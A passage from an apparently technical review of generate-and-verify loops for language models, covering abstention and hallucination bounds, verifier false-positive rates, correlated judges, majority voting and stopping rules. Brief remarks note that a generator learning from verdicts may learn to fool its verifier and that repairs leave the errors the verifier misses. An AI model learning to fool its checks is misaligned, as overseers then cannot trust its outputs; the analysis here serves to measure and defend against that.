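The 13 are also a smaller achievement than the number suggests. Feng and colleagues count five as apparently new solutions and eight as solutions already in the literature, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* credits the agent with four. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, warns against reading 13/700 as a rate of successful proofs, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and nobody had independently checked that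 all 700 problems were open.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records a larger release later in the year, in which OpenAI published 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half were unverified at release. The yield was roughly one family for every eleven problems, but H remains unknown until somebody checks the unverified results.

### Long plans and feedback

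Valid answers become scarce more predictably as plans get longer. If each of a plan's T steps has at most a γ chance of making progress, the earlier limit gives ρ ≤ γ^T. A step makes progress if its action is physically possible and leads to a state from which the robot can still reach its goal in the remaining steps.

With γ = 0.9 and T = 100, ρ is at most 0.0027%. With c = 0.9 and β = 5%, the permitted range then starts at about 125,000 rounds. To keep q·ε_fp at or below 5% over that many rounds, the verifier may accept at most one wrong plan in 2.5 million. The summed bound relaxes this to about one in 800,000, which is still far too low a rate for an operator to confirm by labelling.

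A generator that learns from rejections can do much better if its valid mass grows fast enough. Soh and Lim prove a theorem on how fast is enough.

Every (α, β)-reliable system returns a valid answer with probability at least 1 − α − β. It can do so only if the generator proposes a valid answer in some round that takes place, so by the union bound, the valid mass summed over all rounds is at least 1 − α − β.

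Suppose the valid mass grows polynomially, so that ρ_j ≤ ρ_1·j^p for some fixed p, and ρ_1 ≤ γ^T. Summing over q rounds and comparing with the condition gives

q ≥ (1 + (p + 1)(1 − α − β) / γ^T)^(1/(p+1)) − 1

For a fixed p this grows exponentially in T. A higher power reduces the exponent but cannot remove it.

Now suppose the valid mass grows geometrically, multiplying by some r > 1 each round until it reaches 1. As shown earlier, abstention is at most β once the total valid mass reaches log(1/β)/c. With geometric growth, the number of rounds needed to reach any fixed total is proportional to log(1/ρ_1), which is proportional to T if ρ_1 is about γ^T.

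The table gives the budgets for γ = 0.9, c = 0.9 and α = β = 5%. The first three rows are lower bounds for any system with that growth, and the last row is a budget that is enough to meet the abstention target.

| Growth of ρ_j | T = 100 | T = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None (p = 0) | at least 34,000 | at least 1.3 billion |
| Linear (p = 1) | at least 260 | at least 50,510 |
| Quadratic (p = 2) | at least 46 | at least 1,564 |
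| Doubling (r = 2) | 18 is enough | 33 is enough |

(The 34,000 is lower than the 125,000 above because it is what any reliable system must have, and the certificate needs more.)

At T = 100, quadratic growth looks almost as good as doubling, but at T = 200 it needs at least 47 times as many rounds. With doubling, each extra step in the plan adds only 0.15 rounds.

Over 18 rounds, q·ε_fp stays at or below 5% if ε_fp is at most 0.28%, which means accepting no more than about one wrong plan in 360. Doubling the valid mass therefore raises the highest allowable ε_fp by a factor of about 7,000. Very long plans can still leave no permitted number of rounds, because the required q keeps growing with T while ε_fp does not shrink. A verifier with ε_fp = 0.1% allows 50 rounds, enough for plans of up to about 310 steps.

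All of this takes ε_fp as fixed while the generator learns from the verdicts, and feedback may also teach it to fool the verifier.

### Checking partial results

A verifier that only accepts or rejects complete plans gives the generator little information, because each rejection rules out only one plan out of an enormous number. Checking part of a plan can rule out many plans at once. If a simulation shows that the arm hits the shelf in the first five steps, then every plan that begins with those steps is invalid, and the generator can skip them all.

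Soh and Lim work out how much this helps. Let the check remove a fraction κ of the probability that the generator gives to invalid plans, and keep every valid one. After rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, the valid mass rises from ρ to

ρ / (1 − κ(1 − ρ))

The check multiplies the odds ρ / (1 − ρ) by exactly 1/(1 − κ), so removing half of the invalid mass doubles the odds each time. While ρ is small, this nearly doubles ρ itself.

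If ρ starts at 0.9^100 and each rejection halves the invalid mass, the lemma's abstention bound falls to 3.8% after 18 rounds. The share of valid plans grows more slowly once it is large, but by then the system no longer depends on that growth.

The calculation assumes that the check never discards a valid plan. If each check also removed a tenth of the valid plans, the odds would rise by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2. A worse problem is that the check could discard every valid plan on some tasks, and later rounds would not recover them.

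An operator can also divide the 100 steps into ten segments of ten and require the verifier to accept each segment before the robot begins the next. A segment is valid with probability at most 0.9^10, or 35%. If every segment reaches this maximum, allowing 15 rounds per segment keeps abstention below 0.5% for each segment and below 5% for the whole plan, which then takes at most 150 rounds. By the summed bound, H stays below 5% if ε_fp is at most 0.24%.

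Checking a plan one segment at a time shifts the difficulty to the verifier. Before accepting a segment, it has to determine whether the robot can still reach the goal from where the segment ends, which may be harder than checking a complete plan. For example, a segment that leaves a cup on the wrong side of a door passes every physical test but still prevents the plan from succeeding.

Planning several actions as one block, known as action chunking, reduces the number of decisions. Fewer probabilities then multiply together, but each block is harder to get right. Soh and Lim expect an intermediate block length to work best. They also note a common compromise in which the robot plans a long block, carries out only the first part, and then plans again.

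### Which accepted candidate to return

So far the system has returned the first candidate that the verifier accepts. Returning an accepted candidate at random instead gives the same rates, as shown earlier.

Returning the candidate with the highest score is a different matter. Iyengar derives the probability that the winner is valid. Let Y be the score of a random valid candidate, and let F(y) be the probability that a fresh candidate, valid or wrong, scores below y. If there are no ties,

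Pr[winner is valid] = q·ρ·E[F(Y)^(q−1)]

Any of the q candidates can win, which gives the factor q. The winner has to be valid, which happens with probability ρ, and the other q − 1 candidates have to score lower.

As q grows, the winner's score approaches the top of the score range, so the share of valid answers approaches the share among the highest-scoring candidates. Under the first-accepted rule, the share of valid answers instead approaches the share among all candidates above the threshold.

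The ten-candidate table from the previous section shows how much the highest-score rule's hallucination rate H can depend on the labels of the top-scoring candidates. If twenty independent candidates have the same distribution as those ten, the highest-score rule returns a wrong answer 11% of the time, and the first-accepted rule with λ = 0.74 does so 17% of the time. Swapping the labels of the two highest-scoring candidates, so that the one at 0.98 is wrong and the one at 0.95 is valid, raises H to 88% for the highest-score rule but leaves it at 17% for the first-accepted rule.

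Real scores differ in the same way. Iyengar tested Weaver, a score that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the highest-scoring of 4 to 64 candidate answers was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected each answer. On GPQA's science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, which was worse than a single call to a judge (46–49%).

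These figures measure only S. Without a threshold, the highest-score rule never abstains, so on GPQA its H was about 57%. With a threshold, it abstains at the same rate as a loop with the same budget.

A certificate for this rule is hard to derive from a formula because it depends on the few candidates with extreme scores. Iyengar's forecast of the highest-score rule's performance on software tasks was 5 points too high with the measured tail of the score distribution and 7 points too low with a Gaussian tail. Labelling the answers that the complete system returns, as described in the previous section, avoids this problem.

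### When another round does more harm than good

The permitted range treats α and β as fixed limits. An operator might instead be able to say how bad a wrong answer is compared with how good a valid one is. Let a valid answer be worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. Another round is then worth running if the answers it returns are right often enough, which means that

error among that round's answers < 1 / (1 + L)

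When the candidates for a single task are independent, this error is the same in every round, so if the first round is worth running, every later one is too. If the first round isn't worth running, the system should not attempt the task.

A mixture of tasks gives a finite answer, because later rounds consist mostly of hard tasks. In the earlier half-and-half mix of easy and hard tasks, the error among a round's answers starts at 11% and keeps rising. The best budgets are:

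| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Break-even error | Best budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | no limit |
| 1 | 50% | 11 |
| 2 | 33% | 7 |
| 4 | 20% | 4 |
| 8 | 11% | 1 |

At L = 9, even the first round loses on average, so the best budget is zero.

Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in 2024 with real programs. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval task from Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models and used the benchmark's original tests as the verifier. The reward was 1 for a correct program and minus the chosen penalty for a wrong one that passed. They shuffled the programs 1,000 times and averaged the reward for every budget up to 200.

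With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though sampling carried no penalty. Across the settings tested, the best limit was often below ten. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

Earlier work counted only benefits, which is equivalent to setting L = 0. With L = 0, the curves keep rising towards the upper limit on S, but when L is positive they bend downward.

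The numbers are dated because the models are from 2023 and 2024, and they are specific to short, human-written test suites for small programming tasks. Code Llama's share of false positives rose slowly with the number of attempts, so its best budgets were much higher at low values of L. Stroebl and colleagues say they have no evidence on the right value of L for any real application. In security work a bug may do far more harm than a correct program does good, while for a throwaway script L could be close to zero.

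To apply the break-even rule to a new system, an operator runs the loop on a labelled sample of tasks, groups the returned answers by round, and stops at the round where the share of wrong answers passes 1/(1 + L). Late rounds return few answers, so the sample has to be large enough to estimate the error rate in those rounds.

### Planning a budget from a pilot

The number of rounds is only one of the choices that compete for the same money. An operator could spend it on a stronger generator with fewer attempts, on a mix of generators, or on a stricter verifier that needs more candidates. Iyengar built a planner called SPLIT that makes these choices together. It works as follows:

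1. Draw a pilot of typically 8 to 64 candidates per task on a set of labelled tasks, and record the verifier's verdicts.
2. Estimate how the valid mass and the verifier's error rates vary between tasks, and how strongly the generators fail on the same tasks.
3. Predict S for every combination of generators, budget and threshold that the operator can afford.
4. Choose the combination with the highest prediction.

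Iyengar fitted the planner on half of each benchmark's tasks and tested its choice on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points of S each method lost compared with the best choice in hindsight, averaged over budgets.

| Method | MATH, simulated verifier | CodeContests, real tests |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Always use the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.94 |
| Divide the budget equally among models | 16.73 | 2.33 |
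| Use the model with the best accuracy per cost | 19.81 | 3.74 |

SPLIT's 12-point lead on MATH overstates its advantage. At the smallest budgets, a single sample from the 70-billion-parameter model exceeds the budget, so the "strongest model" rule returns nothing. SPLIT instead draws three samples from an 8-billion-parameter model and solves 36% of the problems. Any sensible operator would make the same choice without a planner. On CodeContests with real tests, the difference between SPLIT and the strongest model was not statistically significant.

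Mixing generators helped less than expected because models tend to fail on the same problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH, a calculation that assumed independent failures predicted a gain of 5 points from mixing, SPLIT predicted 2.4, and the actual gain was 1.6. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 had no solution from any of 175 submitted systems. If a pilot finds no valid candidates for a task, more rounds mainly add chances for a false acceptance.

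### Setting the threshold and the budget together

Iyengar's clearest result comes from software agents on SWE-bench Verified, where a language model scored each patch and the system accepted those that scored at least 0.5. With one attempt per issue, this filter lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected about 23% of the correct patches and the agent could not try again.

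The ten-candidate table explains why the best threshold depends on the budget. For each budget, this is the threshold with the highest S:

| Budget | Best threshold | S | H | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 (or lower) | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.74 | 81% | 16% | 3% |
| 20 | 0.98 | 88% | 0% | 12% |

With one or two rounds, rejecting a valid candidate leaves at most one more attempt, so the verifier should be lenient. With twenty, the system can accept only candidates that are almost certainly valid. SPLIT followed this pattern on SWE-bench Verified, using no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. Over all budgets, it lost 0.33 points relative to the best choice in hindsight, compared with 2.62 for a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 3.58 for no filter.

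SPLIT came this close only when it let the verifier's error rates vary between issues. The verifier was more lenient on easy issues. A version with pooled error rates wrongly chose the strictest threshold for 16 attempts and lost 2.36 points.

The filter can still be worthwhile even though it lowered S from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's planner maximises S, so it scores a wrong patch and an abstention both as zero. Without the filter, the agent returned a wrong patch for 67.5% of the issues. If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good (L = 1), the filter is a net benefit as long as it accepts fewer than 89% of the wrong patches. It almost certainly did, since the verifier scored a correct patch above a wrong one 79% of the time. An operator who has to certify H would therefore want the filter even for a single attempt, and would need to change what a planner maximises before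 adopting its choice of threshold.

Stopping at the first acceptance saves money at any threshold. In simulations based on the CodeContests measurements, it matched the fixed plan's success with 5–25% less budget, and the savings were largest for large budgets. Using the saved budget on tasks that had no accepted candidate yet raised S by 0.56 points on average. But these tasks are disproportionately hard, and an accepted answer to a hard task is more likely to be wrong. Iyengar notes that the more elaborate version of this policy does not account for the risk that a false acceptance ends a task.

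A planner can choose well even when its forecasts are inaccurate, because an error that affects all options equally does not change their order. On MATH, the largest error in SPLIT's predictions averaged 11.1 points across budgets, but its choices lost only 0.54. The operator therefore cannot treat SPLIT's forecast of S as a certificate, and still has to calibrate the complete loop on fresh labelled tasks to get one.

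## Asking the verifier more than once, or asking several verifiers

Running more checks on each candidate can raise the ceiling set by c/ε_fp because it changes that ratio, whereas running more rounds cannot. The system runs k checks, using one verifier repeatedly or several different ones, and combines the verdicts. The all-accept rule passes a candidate only if every check accepts it, while majority voting requires more than half to accept.

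Together, the checks and the rule for combining their verdicts act as one verifier. Let T_k be the probability that a valid candidate passes this verifier and F_k the probability that a wrong one does. T_k and F_k replace c and ε_fp in the earlier bounds. The benefit depends on how often the checks err on the same candidate. A deterministic test suite run ten times gives the same verdict each time, so repeating it doesn't change T_k or F_k.

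### Independent verdicts

Suppose the verdicts are independent once we know whether the candidate is valid. Under the all-accept rule, T_k = c^k and F_k = ε_fp^k. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives the result from Bayes' rule:

valid : wrong among answers = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × (c / ε_fp)^k

Each check multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the error among answers falls exponentially. These are the rates for the earlier hard task (ρ = 0.01, c = 0.9, ε_fp = 0.02) with 100 rounds:

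| Checks per candidate | H | A | S | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 5.4% | 29.6% | 69% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 42.6% | 54.7% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 48.1% | 51.9% | 0.1% |

The second check removes nearly all the wrong answers, and the system returns more valid answers because fewer runs end in a false acceptance. The third check slightly lowers S because it also rejects a tenth of the remaining valid candidates.

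Majority voting rejects fewer valid candidates. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, apply Hoeffding's inequality to it. If ε_fp is below ½, then

F_k ≤ exp(−2k(½ − ε_fp)²)

They tested this by asking a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick out a word by its position in a sentence, such as the seventh word. It succeeded in 33% to 59% of attempts, depending on the sentence. A synthetic judge took the true label and flipped it with probability 0.25. A candidate answer had to pass one verdict from this judge and then a majority vote of up to 17 more verdicts.

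For the hardest sentence, the formulas predict an error rate among answers of 40% after the single verdict and 0.8% after a vote of 17. The measured rates over 10,000 runs followed these predictions. Rautenberg and Schippkus take this as evidence that independence is a reasonable assumption for simple tasks. That may be true of the model's answers, but the judge's errors were independent by construction because they came from a random number generator.

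Five checks with the same judge under the all-accept rule would also reduce the error to 0.8%, but they would reject 76% of valid candidates, so the system would need about 13 candidates per returned answer instead of 4.

If the verdicts are independent, the all-accept rule works whenever c is greater than ε_fp. Majority voting also needs ε_fp to be below ½ and c to be above ½. If a judge accepts 90% of valid candidates and 60% of wrong ones, a majority vote over enough verdicts accepts nearly every candidate, valid or wrong.

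### Repeated checking with regeneration

Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, let the operator choose the number of approvals required. Their design, repeated checking with regeneration, works as follows:

1. Generate a sample of responses, label each as good or bad, and have the checker judge each one 50 times.
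2. From the approval rates, predict the error among answers and the cost for every combination of k checks and m required approvals.
3. Choose the cheapest combination that meets the target.
4. In use, generate a response and check it k times. If it gets fewer than m approvals, discard it and generate another.

A response with approval rate a passes with probability

P(a) = Σ C(k, i)·aⁱ·(1 − a)^(k − i), with i running from m to k

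Suppose each response is checked k times, each check takes d times as much compute as generating a response, and a fresh response passes with probability s. Each returned answer then takes, on average, (1 + kd)/s times the compute of generating one response. The loop has no limit on rounds, so it never abstains.

Watts and Sokol predict the error in two ways. The simpler method uses the same approval rate for all bad responses. The other uses a separate rate for each sampled response, which allows for some bad responses being more convincing than others. They tested both methods on GPT-4o-mini, which had to stick to a correct mathematics answer when a user objected, and on a GPT-3.5 customer-service bot, which had to keep a password secret.

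| | Mathematics | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Bad responses without checks | 62% | 22% |
| Approval rate, good responses | 73% | 95% |
| Approval rate, bad responses | 21% | 18% |
| Predicted error, one shared rate | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Predicted error, individual rates | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Measured error, 1,000 accepted responses | 15.6% | 3.2% |

The paper gives the settings as six checks and four approvals, but the shared-rate predictions match the formula only with three approvals. With four, the formula would give 3.7% and 0.4%.

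The shared-rate prediction for the password task was also close to the measured error partly because the pilot had overestimated the share of bad responses, at 22% instead of about 15%. This partly offset an underestimate of how many bad responses would pass. The system generated 1,137 responses and rejected 137, 136 of them bad. It also accepted 32 bad responses, so 19% of the 168 bad responses passed, whereas a shared approval rate of 18% implies that only 8% would.

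Watts and Sokol prove that the error falls exponentially with cost if the response with the highest approval rate is a good one. They estimate that, even when each response has its own approval rate, reducing the error to one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked answer on the mathematics task and 160 times as much on the password task. But the password estimate rests on only 11 bad responses. Even if none of the 11 passes the check every time, up to 24% of all bad responses could, at 95% confidence. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee that the response with the highest approval rate is good when there are so many possible responses.

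### Why later checks catch fewer errors

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens to the all-accept rule when some wrong candidates are more convincing than others. Each wrong candidate has its own acceptance probability a, drawn from a distribution G. Given a, the checks are independent, so the candidate passes all k with probability a^k. Averaging over the wrong candidates gives

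F_k = E[a^k]

which is the k-th moment of G. The false-positive rate ε_fp is the first moment, E[a].

Suppose half of the wrong candidates each have a 10% chance of passing any one check by the verifier, and the other half each have a 50% chance. The first check passes 30% of the wrong candidates. Five in six of those are from the 50% group, so the second check passes 43% of them. The third passes 48% of the rest, and later pass rates approach 50%. After three checks, 6.3% of the wrong candidates remain, whereas independent checks with ε_fp = 0.3 would leave 2.7%.

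The same happens for any G in which a varies. A wrong candidate that has passed j checks passes the next with probability F_{j+1}/F_j. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, F_{j+1}² ≤ F_j·F_{j+2}, so this probability never falls as j increases. Compared with independent verdicts, the first check gives the same improvement and each later check gives less.

How quickly the benefit fades depends on how many wrong candidates have a close to 1. Han uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here u and v. Its moments are simple products:

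F_k = [u / (u + v)] × [(u + 1) / (u + v + 1)] × ⋯ × [(u + k − 1) / (u + v + k − 1)]

After j checks, the next one rejects a share v/(u + v + j) of the remaining wrong candidates, which is roughly v/j for large j. Adding up these shares over k checks gives about v·log k, so F_k falls in proportion to k^(−v). This decay is polynomial, so doubling the number of checks divides the remaining errors by 2^v, whereas doubling the number of independent checks would square F_k.

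In Han's main example, the verifier accepts every valid candidate, ρ = 0.5, ε_fp = 0.3, and two verdicts on the same wrong candidate have a correlation of 0.3. This gives u = 0.7 and v ≈ 1.63. The last column follows from the product above.

| Checks | Valid among answers, assuming independence | Valid among answers, true value | Wrong candidates reaching this check that pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
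| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

At ten checks, the independence formula underestimates the error by a factor of about 3,000. Making 99% of answers valid takes 15 checks instead of the 4 given by the formula, and making 99.9% valid takes about 65 instead of 6.

This is a single-author preprint, and Han tested the theory only on synthetic data. The "true" values are those of a simulated verifier whose errors follow the assumed distribution. The inequality above holds without assuming a Beta distribution, but how much reliability a real system loses depends on its own G.

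### The ceiling from blind spots

The Beta model still lets the error fall to zero eventually. Blind spots do not. If the verifier accepts a share B of the wrong candidates every time, F_k can never fall below B. Even if the verifier also accepts every valid candidate, the share of valid answers among those returned is then at most

ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)B)

With B = 1%, the ceiling is 97.7% on the easy task (ρ = 0.3) and 50% on the hard one. An operator who starts with ε_fp = 2% and adds checks until only errors in the blind spots get through will still have a system that is wrong half the time on the hard task. The bound H ≤ q·w still holds when there are blind spots, provided that w counts every wrong candidate that passes the full set of checks.

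### When more checks do harm

Repeated checks also reject valid candidates. If each valid candidate has its own acceptance probability b, then T_k = E[b^k], and the checks multiply the odds of a valid answer by E[b^k]/E[a^k]. This ratio can fall as k grows. In Han's example, the wrong candidates are as before and b has a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.67:

| Checks | Valid candidates that pass | Valid among answers, assuming independence | Valid among answers, true value |
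|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 33% | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 18% | 98.2% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 99.97% | 75.1% |
| 20 | 1.0% | about 100% | 62.3% |

Few valid candidates here are so clearly right that they always pass, while some wrong ones almost always pass. By the sixth check, 76% of the remaining valid candidates pass, compared with 78% of the remaining wrong ones, so the check lowers the share of valid answers. As more checks are added, that share goes to zero.

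Regeneration does not avoid this in a loop on one task, though Han suggests it does because a rejected valid candidate then only leads to another attempt. The share of valid answers among those returned is exactly ρT_k/(ρT_k + (1 − ρ)F_k) for any number of rounds, so it falls whenever T_k falls faster than F_k.

Majority voting can do harm in a different way, because it amplifies whatever most checks already conclude about a candidate. A candidate that checks accept 75% of the time will almost certainly win a large vote, whether or not it is valid. Iyengar proves that k votes lower the ceiling on valid answers, relative to one verdict, exactly when

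F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

that is, when voting inflates false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

In his example, ρ = 0.4, and the judge accepts 60% of the wrong candidates with probability 0.75 each and the rest with probability 0.05 each. A very large vote raises the acceptance rate of wrong candidates from 47% to 60%. If the judge always accepts 90% of the valid candidates and never accepts the others, voting doesn't change their acceptance rate, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If the judge instead accepts each valid candidate with probability 0.6, the vote raises their acceptance rate from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%. An increase in false acceptances therefore doesn't by itself show that voting does harm.

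### Voting by real judges

Iyengar tested the condition on stored verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each simulated call used one of the eight judges, chosen at random.

| Nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of valid answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Tasks on which the ceiling changed as stated | fell on 61% | rose on 86% |
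| Mean ceiling across tasks | flat, at about 0.72 | 0.569 to 0.638 |
| Change in S with 64 candidates | almost none | +4.8 points |

For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers on MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted the answer. A single call accepted a wrong answer 51% of the time, so eight independent judges with that rate would reach that level of agreement on only about 15% of the wrong answers. Voting could not correct these errors because most judges shared them. On GPQA, a majority accepted wrong answers less often, so voting removed some of them.

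The extra calls also leave less money for generating candidates. When a judge call cost as much as a candidate, always using nine calls lost 1.7 points of S on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA, compared with the best choice in hindsight. Always using one call lost 0.1 points on MATH-500 and 2.6 on GPQA. Voting helped on GPQA only when the operator also chose how many calls to buy.

These simulations provide little evidence about panels of more than eight judges, because repeated random calls to the same eight converge on their majority vote.

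### Estimating the correlation from two verdicts

An operator can measure how strongly verdicts depend on each other by checking each wrong candidate twice. The candidates should be the deployed generator's own errors, and the verifier has to have some randomness, as a language model does when its sampling temperature is above zero. The procedure is:

1. Let F_1 be the share of all verdicts that accept.
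2. Let F_2 be the share of candidates accepted both times.
3. Compute the correlation r = (F_2 − F_1²) / [F_1(1 − F_1)].

Suppose the verifier judges each of 1,000 wrong candidates twice, accepting 153 both times, 294 once and 553 never. Then F_1 = 0.3, F_2 = 0.153 and the correlation is r = 0.063/0.21 = 0.3, as in Han's main example. In his simulation with 4,000 wrong candidates and a true correlation of 0.3, two verdicts per candidate gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave an almost exact estimate.

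Rearranging the formula shows why even a small correlation matters. A wrong candidate that has passed one check passes a second with probability ε_fp + r(1 − ε_fp). When ε_fp is small, this is close to r. The table applies it to two checks on the hard task, with independent verdicts on valid candidates:

| Correlation on wrong candidates | Chance that the second check errs too | Error among answers |
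|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4.7% |
| 0.07 | 9% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 31% | 43% |
| 0.56 | 57% | 58% |

Two verdicts determine F_2 but leave a wide range of possible values for F_10. The counts above fit Han's Beta distribution, under which 98.2% of answers are valid after ten checks. They fit equally well if 11.4% of wrong candidates are blind spots and the verifier accepts each of the others 21% of the time, but then only 89.8% of answers are valid. At the other extreme, they fit if the verifier always rejects 41% of wrong candidates and accepts each of the rest 51% of the time, which gives 99.9%. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports the same limitation for voting, where even exact knowledge of the first two moments leaves a range of possible accuracies for larger votes.

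Blind spots are particularly hard to detect without many verdicts per candidate. Han simulated one verifier that always accepted 10% of the wrong candidates and another that accepted the same share 97% of the time. Their ceilings are 91% and 100%, but five verdicts per candidate hardly distinguished the two verifiers, and the difference was clear only in the test with 50.

To compute a certificate without modelling the correlation, the operator can run all k checks on every calibration candidate and count how many wrong candidates pass. The exact binomial bound then applies directly to F_k, with the number of candidates as the sample size. Counting each verdict as a separate observation would make the bound too tight. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, show how much this matters when comparing two sets of responses. They used ten judges, made by running five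 models with two prompts each. In samples of 100 pairs, treating the judges' 1,000 votes as independent produced a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair was treated as one observation.

The 99.9994% in Han's table is an extrapolation and corresponds to an F_10 of about six in a million. Certifying that rate by direct counting at 95% confidence would take about half a million labelled wrong candidates, with none accepted.

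### Choosing a different kind of check

If the correlation is high, Han recommends changing the verifier instead of adding more checks. The simplest change is to use another model.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how much a verifier raised the share of valid answers above the generator's own accuracy. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked those of related models, and largest when they checked those of another family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

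That is a reason to separate the verifier from the generator. It does not follow that two verifiers from different families will err independently of each other. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of judges:

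effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli's panel of nine judges is equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges would never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Giving the better judges more weight, or using other established ways of combining the votes, closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges. Some of the shared errors may reflect disputed labels, since the items came from a dataset on which human annotators often disagree. But the panel was also equivalent to only two independent judges on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

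The evidence is mixed on whether using judges from different model families helps. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 judge configurations on labelling shopping data and found correlations between judges of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Together, the 21 were equivalent to 2.6 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found no such advantage across families on RewardBench. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

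Errors of these and other leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, partly because the small models made many mistakes that the leading ones did not. A panel of eleven that mixed both kinds had 3.8 effective judges and a majority accuracy of 91.5%, while the three leading models alone had 1.4 effective judges and a majority accuracy of 93.3%. The effective number describes the precision of the average vote, so a panel with a higher number can still be less accurate. Under the all-accept rule, a weak judge would also reject many valid candidates.

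These correlations cannot be used directly in a certificate because they cover errors of every kind, while F_k depends only on how verdicts agree on wrong candidates.

Running a program tests its behaviour directly, so it can catch a bug that every model overlooks when reading the code. Errors from stronger generators pass fixed test suites more often, but fresh random inputs can expose some of them. A language model that reads the code may also notice a case that both the code and the tests miss.

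Rule-based checkers can also fail on different answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of programs that decide whether two mathematical answers are equivalent, found that one checker rejected 50% of equivalent answers that differed in their spacing, while another rejected 4.4%. The second checker rejected 35% of equivalent answers with square roots, while a third checker rejected 0.2%. The all-accept rule is the wrong choice for errors like these because it would combine all the false rejections. Accepting an answer if any checker accepts it raises T_k, and F_k is at most the sum of the individual false-positive rates.

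External evidence, such as a database record or a measurement, can catch false claims that all the models learned from the same training data, but only if the source is independent of the generator. If the generator and the verifier rely on the same faulty web page, the verifier will confirm the error.

A formal proof removes the need for repeated checks, because a sound proof checker never accepts a wrong proof. But the generator has to produce a complete formal proof, so ρ may be much lower. The remaining risk is an error in translating the original question. If a model states the theorem incorrectly, the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong claim, and it will do so again on every later run. Certification therefore requires measuring the translation error rate separately, on a sample of questions whose formal statements experts have checked.

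## Stopping rules for generators that learn from the verifier

Many generators revise a rejected candidate instead of starting again. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), for example, an agent queries a noisy verifier several times about its current plan, then either commits to the plan or repairs it. Such feedback can raise the valid mass quickly, which long plans need. But repairs tend to remove the errors that the verifier detects and leave the ones it misses, so wrong candidates in later rounds pass at a higher rate than the first-round ε_fp.

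Suppose ρ = 0.3 and c = 0.9 in every round, but ε_fp starts at 2% and doubles each round:

| Round | ε_fp | Chance of reaching the round | Chance of returning a wrong answer in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 100% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 4% | 71.6% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 8% | 50.3% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 16% | 33.9% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 32% | 20.9% | 4.7% |

H is the sum of the last column, 14.7%. An operator who put the first-round rate into q·ε_fp would have certified H ≤ 10%. The proof still works if each round has its own rate, but the bound becomes the sum of the five rates, 62%. The tighter summed bound gives 17.1%, because it caps the chance of reaching round j at 0.73^(j − 1) and counts only the 70% of candidates that are wrong.

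Compared with a constant ε_fp of 2%, abstention falls from 19% to 11% while the error rate among answers rises from 4.9% to 16%, so an operator who watches only the abstention rate would think the system had improved.

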